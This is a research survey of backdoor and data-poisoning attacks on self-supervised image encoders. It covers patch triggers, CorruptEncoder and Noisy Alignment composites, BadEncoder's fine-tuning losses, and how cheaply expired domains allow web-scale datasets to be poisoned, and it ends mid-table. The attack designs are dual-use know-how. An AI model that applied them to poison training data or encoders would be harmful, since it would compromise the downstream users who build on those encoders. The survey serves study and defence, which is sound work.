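# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on self-supervised encoders, and why imperceptible triggers struggle there

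## What is a self-supervised encoder, and what does it mean to plant a backdoor in one?

A self-supervised encoder is a neural network trained on unlabelled images to turn an input, here an image, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Its training task is made from the data itself, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. Other people then build on the encoder. With a few hundred labelled pictures, they can train a small classifier on the feature vectors and get good accuracy without training a large network.

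A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it produces the output the attacker chose. Encoders are attractive targets because every classifier later built on one can inherit its backdoor. But an attacker who poisons unlabelled data has no labels to manipulate, and self-supervised training usually crops, recolours and blurs every image at random, which tends to damage faint triggers. Most research on these attacks addresses one of these two difficulties.

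### One image through the pipeline

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a training method called SimCLR. An encoder's makers might use it to train on a million unlabelled images, including a photograph of a truck. The training program first makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of the photograph. One might show only the cab, tinted orange, and the other nearly the whole truck, mirrored and in grey. Two views of the same image form a positive pair.

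Both views go through the same encoder, by default a standard image network called ResNet-50, which outputs 2,048 numbers per view. A small extra network, the projection head, compresses these to 128. For each batch, the program adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the loss, a number that is low when the truck's two short vectors resemble each other more than they resemble the vectors of other images. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

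A downstream user freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and trains a linear classifier on the 2,048 numbers it outputs for each image. Using this method with a wider version of the encoder, Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 classes, which matched an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network on 1% of the labels, about 13 images per class, the right class was among its top five guesses 85.8% of the time.

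### The contrastive loss

The usual loss is InfoNCE. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, use a simple form of it, equivalent to this:

$$\text{loss}(q) = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

Here *q* is the vector of one view, *k*₊ is the vector of the other view of the same image, and *s*₊ is the similarity between the two. The other *K* similarities, numbered from *s*₁, each compare *q* with a negative, which is the vector of another image. All vectors have length 1, and the similarity of two vectors is their dot product, which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The temperature *τ* is a positive constant, and a smaller *τ* exaggerates differences in similarity. The logarithm is natural. The fraction is the probability that a classifier choosing among the *K* + 1 candidates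 would correctly pick *k*₊ as the partner of *q*.

Suppose *τ* = 0.5 and there are two negatives, a picture of a bus and a picture of a frog. The truck's second view has similarity 0.9 to the first, the bus 0.1 and the frog −0.2. The three exponentials are e^1.8 ≈ 6.05, e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67, which add up to 7.94. The fraction is 6.05/7.94 ≈ 0.76 and the loss is about 0.27. Now suppose the recolouring changes the encoder's output so much that the two truck views have similarity only 0.3. The first exponential drops to 1.82, the fraction drops to 0.49, and the loss rises to 0.71.

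The gradient of the loss also pulls *q* towards *k*₊ more strongly in the second case. Its strength is (1 − fraction)/*τ*, which is 0.48 in the first case and 1.02 in the second. Training therefore corrects the encoder most strongly when an augmentation (a random alteration of a training image) has changed its output. Over many images, the encoder learns to ignore whatever the augmentations alter.

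### Four methods and two pressures

SimCLR takes its negatives from the same batch, so it works best with very large batches. A batch of 8,192 images gives 16,382 negatives per pair. MoCo, the method of He and colleagues, instead takes its negatives from a queue of vectors from earlier batches. A second encoder produces these vectors. Its weights are a slowly changing moving average of the first encoder's weights, which keeps old and new vectors comparable.

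BYOL uses no negatives. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, train one network, through an extra predictor, to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on the other view. SimSiam also uses no negatives, and it drops the slowly updated copy. Without negatives, an encoder can collapse, giving every image the same vector and satisfying the loss perfectly. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that SimSiam avoids this because it treats one side of each pair as a fixed target and sends no gradient through it. When they removed that step, ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance level. Papers on backdoors mostly count all four methods as contrastive learning, with or without negatives, and this report does too.

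Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, separated the InfoNCE loss into two pressures and gave each a measure:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^{2}}$$

Here 𝔼 is an average, *f* is the encoder with its output scaled to length 1, *x* and *y* are two views of one image, *x* and *x′* are independent draws from the data, and *α* and *t* are positive constants. Alignment draws the views of one image together, and uniformity spreads different images evenly over the sphere of possible vectors. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss minus a constant that depends only on that number approaches a sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises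 one term, and perfect uniformity, where an encoder can achieve it, minimises the other. No encoder can achieve both perfectly on a finite set of images.

BYOL and SimSiam have no uniformity term, but their vectors still spread out. Chen and He checked this for SimSiam and found about as much variation as you'd expect from points scattered over the whole sphere.

### The standard augmentations

The augmentations determine what the encoder learns to ignore, so their settings matter for any trigger. These are the published ImageNet settings for three of the methods. A percentage on its own is the chance that the program alters a given view.

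| Alteration | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop, resized to full size | always; keeps 8–100% of the area | always; keeps 8–100% | always; keeps 20–100% |
| Left-right flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour jitter | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Jitter strength: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Conversion to grey | 20% | 20% | 20% |
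| Gaussian blur | 50% | 100% for one view, 10% for the other | as in SimCLR; none on CIFAR-10 |
| Solarisation (inverts bright pixels) | none | 0% for one view, 20% for the other | none |

A brightness strength of 0.4 allows shifts of up to roughly 40% in either direction. If each view has a 20% chance of losing its colour, at least one of the two views loses it in 36% of pairs. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes.

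The heavy colour changes are meant to stop the encoder from matching crops by colour alone. Two crops of one photograph usually share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms are enough to tell images apart, so an encoder could match the crops without learning what the photograph shows. Raising the colour distortion from an eighth of full strength to full strength increased SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%, so people who train with labels have little reason to distort colour that much. A trigger that works in supervised learning may therefore never have been tested against such strong colour distortion.

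### What a backdoor means without labels

The attacker picks a target class, such as "truck", and wants the downstream classifier to assign every triggered input to that class while treating other inputs normally. Three numbers describe an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data the attacker has altered. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker wants to keep high to avoid suspicion.

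An ASR is hard to interpret without its floor, the percentage of test images that a classifier would put in the target class if it ignored the trigger. With ten balanced classes the floor is about 10%, because about 10% of the images belong to the target class. With 100 classes it is about 1%. Some experimenters leave the target class out of the triggered test set, which lowers the floor to around 2% for a ten-class classifier with 82% accuracy and evenly spread errors. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) report that one attack on SimCLR with a poisoning rate of 1% reached an ASR of 98.3% on CIFAR-10 and 42.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Although the ImageNet figure is lower, it is about forty times the 1% floor.

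In supervised learning, an attacker can easily plant a backdoor by pasting the trigger on pictures of cats and labeling them "truck". Nothing else in the pictures predicts that label, so the network reduces its error by associating the trigger with "truck". "Clean-label" attacks put the trigger only on real trucks, but the labels still directly train the network to classify triggered images as trucks.

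Self-supervised training uses no labels, so the attacker can't mislabel images as "truck". The loss depends only on which views came from the same image. However, the encoder tends to map images of trucks to a particular region of feature space, and the attacker has to make it map triggered images there too, whatever they show. The downstream user then unknowingly completes the attack by training a classifier on correctly labelled trucks, which ties the label "truck" to that region.

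### Two positions for the attacker

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues published an early poisoning attack on unlabelled images in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). They distinguish two routes, and the rest of the field has kept to them.

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker releases altered images on the web and hopes that someone's scraper collects them. The attacker controls only the pixels of a few images. Saha and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the network's architecture, optimiser or settings. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know which contrastive method the victim uses, but does have a few target-class images that resemble the training data. The attacker cannot choose the augmentations, so the trigger has to survive whatever the victim applies.

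In a training-control attack, the attacker modifies an encoder's weights and then distributes the encoder. BadEncoder, for example, starts from a clean encoder and needs some of the attacker's own unlabelled images and a few reference inputs, which are images of the target class whose features the triggered inputs should match. The attacker can inspect every feature vector and choose the loss, but has no access to the downstream classifier, which the user trains later and in private.

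A poisoner has more reason to hide the trigger than the maker of a poisoned encoder, because someone could notice it in the training data, while the encoder's maker never has to show anyone a triggered training image. This difference may not matter much, since Saha and colleagues point out that surely nobody had looked through the billion Instagram images used to train one large encoder. A trigger that people cannot see is still useful when the attacker activates the backdoor, because someone may be looking at the input then.

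### Can anyone get poisoned images into a web-scale dataset?

For a long time, papers on poisoning assumed that an attacker could tamper with the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on the list expires, whoever buys it can change the images that later users download. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of captioned images. For $1,000, the shares were at least 0.05% and 0.10% respectively. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken almost a year and some domains had expired in that time.

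People still download these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset, returned nothing harmful, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate, private experiment, they replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained an image-text model on that copy. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. This shows that poisoning a tiny fraction of a dataset can do harm, but the attack targeted particular pictures and used no trigger, so it doesn't show that a backdoor would work at the same fraction. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

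Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of their training set of unlabelled images, fifty times the share of LAION-400M that $60 buys. But their 0.5% was only about 650 images, while 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000. The owner of an expired domain can serve any picture from it, so all 40,000 could be pictures of trucks with the trigger added. The captions stay fixed, but this doesn't matter when the victim trains on images alone.

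It therefore matters a great deal whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned samples. For text, it is fairly clearly the number. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them about equally, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. We can only guess whether image encoders behave the same way until somebody measures it at that scale. If they do, poisoning a web-scale dataset is easier than the percentages suggest.

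The obvious defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if a single byte does, and to discard any download that doesn't match. Six datasets added such hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers. But of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 collection, only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. Most of the mismatches seem to occur because sites resize and re-encode their pictures.

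Some datasets are still distributed as lists of image addresses. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the 12.8-billion-sample CommonPool dataset, describes a table of addresses, captions and metadata, from which each user must download the images separately. The table includes image hashes, so users can check their downloads if they are willing to discard any that don't match. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US government research programme on backdoors, calls web-scale poisoning "increasingly practical" and urges organisations to verify where their data came from, but it relies on the same 2023 work and adds no new measurements.

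In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues published *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which estimates how much of what a stranger posts in public comment sections would survive the filtering that language-model developers apply. They simulated the posts rather than making them. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of crawled pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of all documents would be poisoned. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated posting. Adverts also let outsiders put content on other people's pages, but none got through, because their main content never appears in the plain text that the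 crawler keeps. Image collections have different filters, so the 0.13% figure does not apply to them.

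## How can poisoned images plant a backdoor when there are no labels?

An attacker who adds a few hundred images to an unlabeled training set can only control which patterns appear together in an image. The simplest attack puts the trigger on images of the target class. Later attacks build composite images so that the trigger and the target class tend to end up in different crops.

### A patch that appears only on trucks

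Saha and colleagues presented a simple version of this attack at the CVPR conference in 2022. The attacker takes pictures of one class, say trucks, and pastes the same small coloured patch at a random place on each. After a victim trains an encoder on these pictures, adding the same patch to a picture of a frog should make the downstream classifier label it "truck".

Saha and colleagues hypothesise that this works in two steps. First, the encoder learns to detect the patch. Two crops of a poisoned truck image often both contain the patch, which looks nearly the same in each even if one crop shows a wheel and the other a windscreen. Almost no other image contains it, so detecting it lets the encoder match the crops easily and keep the contrastive loss low. Second, because the patch appears only with trucks, the encoder learns to represent it as another part of a truck. At test time, adding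 the patch to an image of a frog is then enough to move the image's feature vector towards those of trucks.

They tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in ten experiments with different target classes and patches. In each experiment, they patched half the images of the target class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the training set. They then trained encoders with several methods, trained linear classifiers on 1% of the labels, and pasted the patch on every validation image.

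MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF match two views of an image. MSF resembles BYOL but also pulls each view towards the nearest neighbours of the other. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that don't compare views. Jigsaw predicts how the tiles of a shuffled picture fit together, and RotNet predicts the angle of a rotated picture. The table gives the number of false positives, which are patched images of other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class.

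| Method | Clean encoder, average | Poisoned encoder, average | Poisoned encoder, lowest and highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 96 and 1,480 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 289 and 3,682 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 14 and 2,520 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 5 and 88 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 13 and 154 |

On images without the patch, the clean encoders gave similar counts (23, 19 and 21 for the first three methods). Poisoning did not reduce accuracy on clean images. With MoCo v2, the poisoned encoder scored 50.1% and the clean encoder 49.9%.

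The results for Jigsaw and RotNet fit the hypothesis, since neither method pulls two views together. But their classifiers' low accuracy, about 20% against 50–60% for the other three methods, weakens this evidence. An encoder that separates classes so poorly doesn't have much of a "Rottweiler" region for the patch to move images into. The patch also had little effect on a masked autoencoder, a more accurate kind of encoder that Saha and colleagues fine-tuned instead of freezing.

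A different control supports the second step, association. Saha and colleagues put the patch on 6,500 images from random classes and trained MoCo v2 on the resulting dataset. The encoder's accuracy on patched images was about 5 points lower than a clean encoder's. Patching only 650 images, all from one class, had lowered accuracy by nearly as much.

The results also varied widely between the ten experiments. With BYOL and "gas mask", the patch sent most of the validation set to the target class. With MSF and "Rottweiler", it sent only 14 images to the target class, yet accuracy fell from 60% on clean images to 39% on patched ones. The patch clearly disturbed that encoder, but it mostly pushed images into incorrect classes other than the target.

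### Why a false-positive count is not an attack success rate

The ImageNet-100 validation set has 5,000 images, of which 4,950 are outside the target class. The average counts above therefore correspond to ASRs of about 9% for MoCo v2, 29% for BYOL and 17% for MSF, compared with less than 0.5% for the clean encoders. The attack increased the errors at least twentyfold but still failed on most images.

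Saha and colleagues also attacked the full 1,000-class ImageNet by patching every Rottweiler image in the training set. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, more than twice the 458 they got for Rottweiler on ImageNet-100 with the same method, MoCo v2. But the full validation set has 50,000 images, so the attack success rate was only about 2%, compared with 9% on ImageNet-100.

Some of the images that missed the target class were classified into similar classes. The five classes with the most false positives were Rottweiler and four other dog breeds. When Saha and colleagues instead spread the poison over ten kinds of cat, five of the ten most affected classes were cats. An attacker who only needs the model to predict any breed of dog succeeds more often than the ASR for one breed suggests.

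These runs also suggest that, for image encoders, the effect depends on the share of images poisoned rather than the number, unlike for the language models discussed earlier. Patching a whole class means poisoning about 1,300 images in either dataset, which is 1% of ImageNet-100 but 0.1% of the full ImageNet. On ImageNet-100 this gave 1,683 false positives on average, an ASR of about 34%, compared with the 2% on the full set. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because the full ImageNet result is for one target class, and the full set has many more dog breeds among which the errors can be spread. Poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet-100, or about 65 images, had almost no effect.

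### Does the trigger have to be in both views?

Another possible explanation for why the attack works is that random cropping sometimes keeps the patch in one view and cuts it out of the other. Training then pulls the view with the patch towards a view of a plain truck, which might teach the encoder to associate the patch with trucks.

Saha and colleagues tested this with MoCo v2. For each poisoned image, they made one view from the patched version and the other from the original. The average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, not far above the clean encoder's 23. In case the encoder had failed to learn what the patch looks like, they also added the patch to both views of another 0.5% of images, chosen at random from all classes. That gave 47 false positives, so the attack's success evidently did not come from pairs with the patch in only one view.

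If only one of two views of the same truck has the patch, the contrastive loss is lowest when the encoder gives both views the same vector. This probably teaches the encoder to ignore the patch, as it learns to ignore augmentations such as colour jitter.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) repeated Saha and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The attack success rate was 33% to 53%, depending on the training method. When they always pasted the patch in the lower right corner, the rate dropped to 10–11%, about what would be expected without a backdoor. Random crops often miss a corner, so two crops of the same image rarely both contain the patch.

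### CorruptEncoder: the trigger in one crop, the object in the other

*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces CorruptEncoder, an attack that relies on the trigger being in only one view. It worked much better than the original attack in the paper's experiments, even though the one-view test seems to rule out any attack of this kind.

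The CorruptEncoder paper argues that Saha and colleagues' poison is weak because both views come from the same picture of a truck, so the encoder can match them by their truck features and has little need to connect the patch with trucks. In CorruptEncoder, the attacker instead cuts an object of the target class, such as a truck, out of a photograph and places it on an unrelated background, with the patch elsewhere on that background. If one random crop then contains only part of the truck and the other contains only the patch and some scenery, the loss is low only when the encoder gives the two views similar vectors. The scenery changes from one poisoned image to the next but the patch does not, so over many images the encoder learns to associate the patch with trucks.

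The attacker can't choose the crops, but can arrange the picture to make useful pairs likely. Zhang and colleagues express the chance of such a pair as

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where *s* is the side length of a square crop and *S* is the largest possible side. The probability that one crop lies entirely inside the object is *p*₁, and the probability that the other contains the whole patch without touching the object is *p*₂. Very small crops fit inside the object but are too small to hold the patch. Very large ones hold the patch but run into the object, or don't fit inside the object at all. Only crops of middling size contribute, and how many of them are useful depends on the layout. Zhang and colleagues worked out which layout makes *p* largest. When they varied the size of the background, the measured ASR peaked where the calculation predicted.

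They trained MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes with 650 poisoned images (0.5%) and built classifiers for four downstream tasks. ImageNet100-A has the same classes as the training data, and ImageNet100-B has 100 different ones. Pets and Flowers are separate datasets of pet breeds and flower species. PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack, joins whole pictures side by side without optimising the layout. The table gives ASRs in per cent.

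| Downstream task | No attack | Saha and colleagues' attack | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100-A | 0.4 | 5.5 | 76.7 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet100-B | 0.4 | 14.3 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Pets | 1.5 | 4.6 | 45.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | 0 | 1 | 44.4 | 89 |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the clean encoder's on all four tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that the attack depends on random cropping. When they trained without it, the ASR on ImageNet100-B fell from 89.9% to 2%. With cropping as the only augmentation, the ASR was still 69.3%. Removing cropping is a poor defense, however, because it also halved the clean accuracy.

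The attack ties the patch to a few particular objects, so if the downstream classifier mislabels those objects, it gives triggered images the same wrong label instead of the target class. This may explain the lower figure for Pets, where the breeds look alike. A variant called CorruptEncoder+ uses some of the poisoned images to bring the encoder's representations of the chosen objects closer to those of other pictures of their class. With five extra pictures of the target breed, it raised the ASR on Pets from 72.1% to 93.6%.

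### Noisy Alignment: suppressing the rest of the picture

Even if the encoder has learned that the trigger patch means "dog", a panda's own features may outweigh the patch when both appear in the same picture. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, ICCV 2025) argues that earlier poisoning attacks neglected the influence of the image's own features.

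They started from attackers who control the training and can directly push the vector of a triggered image, *v*, towards the vector of a target-class image, *u*, which has length 1. Any *v* splits into a part along *u*, of length *α* when *v* points broadly the same way as *u*, and a part at right angles to it, *v*⊥. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is then

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

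An attacker can raise the similarity by increasing *α*, which strengthens the link between the trigger and the target class, or by shrinking *v*⊥, which holds everything else about the picture, including the panda. If *α* is 0.6 and *v*⊥ has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving *v*⊥ raises it to 0.83 without changing *α*.

To get both effects from poisoned data alone, Chen, Gui and colleagues paste the trigger on ordinary pictures of any class and join each picture to one from the target class. They too calculate a layout that makes it likely that one crop will contain the trigger and part of the ordinary picture, and that a second, non-overlapping crop will lie within the target-class picture. Training on such pairs teaches the encoder to map the trigger to the target class and to ignore whatever surrounds the trigger. The backgrounds in CorruptEncoder presumably have some of this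 effect too, so the attacks may differ less in practice than in the theory.

With 0.5% poisoning on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment reached the attack success rates (ASRs) below. In the "Pairs supplied directly" comparison, Chen, Gui and colleagues fed triggered and target-class images to the ordinary contrastive loss as ready-made positive pairs, which a poisoner cannot do.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
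|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' attack | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Pairs supplied directly | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |

In the last row, the unmodified contrastive loss plants an almost perfect backdoor when given the right pairs. Poisoning is less effective mostly because random cropping produces those pairs only some of the time. As with CorruptEncoder, training without random cropping stops the attack.

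### Do the findings conflict?

Saha and colleagues found that a trigger has almost no effect when it appears in only one view, but the composite attacks depend on this arrangement. The results are compatible because the view without the trigger differs between the two cases. The table shows the kind of pair each poison is meant to produce.

| Poison | First view | Second view | Easiest way to match them |
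|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' attack | truck and patch | truck and patch | by the truck, the patch or both |
| Their one-view test | truck and patch | the same truck, no patch | by the truck, ignoring the patch |
| CorruptEncoder | patch on scenery | truck | by tying the patch to trucks |
| Noisy Alignment | patch on an unrelated picture | truck | by tying the patch to trucks and ignoring the rest |

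Whether the encoder learns the patch depends on what else the two views share. In the one-view test, both views show the truck, so the encoder can match them without the patch, and giving the patch any weight only makes the match worse. In the composite attacks, the views share almost nothing, and the patch is the only thing in the first view that reliably predicts the second.

Chen, Gui and colleagues make a similar argument from information theory. If both views contain both the trigger and the target object, the encoder can use the other information the views share as a shortcut, which weakens the attack. That describes Saha and colleagues' original poison fairly well; the poison works, but less well than a composite can.

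A trigger has to survive in both views when the poison is made by adding it to target-class pictures, which is how an attacker would normally use an imperceptible trigger. Composites need the trigger to survive in only one view, but they are conspicuous, because anyone who looked at a Noisy Alignment image would see two photographs stuck together.

### How well do the numbers hold up?

The proposed mechanisms are more consistent with one another than the measured results are. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) re-ran six poisoning attacks in a single set-up, with 1% poisoning, to see whether dataset owners could use them to mark their data. Noisy Alignment still worked well, with an attack success rate above 88% for all four training methods on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, its success rate was about 85%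 with MoCo v2 and close to 100% with the other three.

Saha and colleagues' attack had an attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 of about 13% with MoCo v2 and 39% with BYOL, and its ASR on ImageNet-100 was near zero. Published ASRs for the same attack on ImageNet classes with MoCo v2 include about 1% (Dai and colleagues), 5.5% (Zhang and colleagues), 9% (Saha and colleagues' own count, converted to a rate) and 50.9% (Chen, Gui and colleagues).

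Several differences could account for this. Dai and colleagues used a patch of the same size on small and large images, and attribute their ImageNet-100 result to the patch covering so little of a large image. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained for longer than Saha and colleagues, and their classifiers were much more accurate. Saha and colleagues' own results for MoCo v2 ranged from 2% to 30% as they changed the target class and the patch together. It's hard to say how much each factor contributes, and a single ASR for this attack means little without details of the set-up.

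Dai and colleagues found that the patch affected the encoder even where the ASR was low. Adding it to CIFAR-10 images of various classes raised their average cosine similarity to one another by 0.05 to 0.16, depending on the training method. In encoders trained on other, clean datasets, the increase was at most 0.06, and for each method it was smaller than in the poisoned encoder. This fits the two-step hypothesis, because the encoder had learned to detect the patch, which drew patched images together, but had tied it only loosely to the target class.

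The results for CorruptEncoder are more puzzling. Dai and colleagues measured an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is the floor, with every training method. They explain that the attack needs a target class that is absent from the training data, because clean pictures of that class interfere with the false association. But Zhang and colleagues got an ASR of 96.2% on ImageNet100-A, where the target class was in the training data. Chen, Gui and colleagues also included the target class when they tested CorruptEncoder+, and its ASR reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, then often declined. They suspect that the uniformity pressure gradually separates the trigger from the objects it was tied to.

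But a late decline doesn't explain why the attack never worked on CIFAR-10. Small images don't obviously explain it either, because Noisy Alignment also uses composites and worked there. Perhaps the few objects CorruptEncoder relies on were poor examples of their class, the weakness Zhang and colleagues describe. Until someone tests this, the 90% figures show what CorruptEncoder can do under favourable conditions, and Noisy Alignment has better independent support.

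Chen, Gui and colleagues also trained supervised networks on Saha and colleagues' poisoned images, with correct labels. The attack success rate was 24.8% on ImageNet-100, lower than with any of the four self-supervised methods, but 80.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than with any of them. So when the attacker can't falsify labels, self-supervised learning is sometimes easier to attack than supervised learning.

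### What the attacker has to know

All of these attacks require pictures of the target class. Saha and colleagues' attack needs one for every poisoned image, because each poisoned image is itself a target-class picture, so 650 poisoned images require 650 pictures of trucks. Noisy Alignment also used one per poisoned image in its main tests. Zhang and colleagues used only three, which they placed on different backgrounds. However, they took those three from the test split of the downstream dataset, so the pictures matched the victim's data more closely than pictures from a random web search would.

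The attacker also has to guess that somebody will build a classifier that includes the target class. The other classes in the task seem to matter less. Zhang and colleagues built three tasks that included the same target, African hunting dog, and one poisoned encoder gave an ASR of about 90% on each. Their results on ImageNet100-B show that the clean training data doesn't need to contain the target class.

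Noisy Alignment gets weaker when the downstream images differ from the training data in more than their classes. Chen, Gui and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet-100 and took both the target-class pictures and the downstream task from another dataset. With 100 other ImageNet classes, the attack success rate was 77% for MoCo v2 and 84% for SimSiam. It fell to 59% and 52% with STL-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and to 43% and 50% with CIFAR-10. An attack with no effect would still score about 10% on a ten-class task, so the drops on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 understate how much the attack weakened.

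If the downstream task doesn't include the target class, the classifier can't give the answer the attacker wanted, but it is still likely to misclassify triggered images. Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with CTRL, their attack that hides a trigger in an image's frequencies. They trained a poisoned SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-100 and used it to build a classifier for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are different. The classifier was right on 55.7% of clean images and 20.5% of triggered ones.

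## What can an attacker do who controls the encoder's training?

An attacker who controls training can build the backdoor into the training loss, whereas a poisoner depends on random cropping to produce useful pairs of views. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) showed in *BadEncoder* how to do this to a clean encoder that has already been trained. The attacker could be the company that trained the encoder, or a stranger who downloads a clean one, adds a backdoor and republishes it on a site such as GitHub.

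The attacker needs some unlabelled images and at least one reference input, such as a photograph of a truck from the web. The usual trigger in BadEncoder's experiments was a white square in the bottom right corner of the image. Saha and colleagues' poisoning attack failed when the trigger was fixed in a corner, but BadEncoder works there because it doesn't need two crops of an image to share the patch.

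### Three demands on the encoder

The attacker copies the clean encoder *f* and fine-tunes the copy, *f′*, to reduce three losses at once:

$$L_0 = -\,\mathbb{E}\; s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,\mathbb{E}\; s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\,\mathbb{E}\; s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is one of the attacker's unlabelled images, *x* ⊕ *e* is the same image with the trigger added, *r* is a reference input, and *s* is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors. 𝔼 is again an average, and the minus signs turn high similarity into low loss. *L*₀ is low when triggered images get the same features as the reference truck, whatever those images show. *L*₁ is low when the reference truck keeps the features it had in the clean encoder, and *L*₂ is low when images without the trigger keep theirs. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three.

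Jia and colleagues left out one loss at a time, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a downstream classifier for STL-10. The same classifier was 76.1% accurate on the clean encoder.

| Loss left out | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| *L*₀ (triggered images match the reference) | 9.5% | 76.5% |
| *L*₁ (the reference keeps its features) | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| *L*₂ (clean images keep their features) | 9.1% | 50.1% |

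Without *L*₀, nothing connects the trigger with trucks, so the ASR stays at the baseline for ten classes. Without *L*₁, the encoder can match the triggered images with the reference truck by moving the truck's features towards theirs, and both may end up in a region that the classifier doesn't label "truck".

Dropping *L*₂ does the most damage. Without it, an encoder could satisfy *L*₀ and *L*₁ perfectly by giving every image the reference truck's old vector, which would make it useless. The encoder actually trained without *L*₂ didn't go that far, but it lost a third of its accuracy. The backdoor also failed, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference truck.

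### Results on tasks unlike the training data

Jia and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, added backdoors, and built classifiers for other datasets, including GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). Each attack used one reference input.

| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, BadEncoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, BadEncoder |
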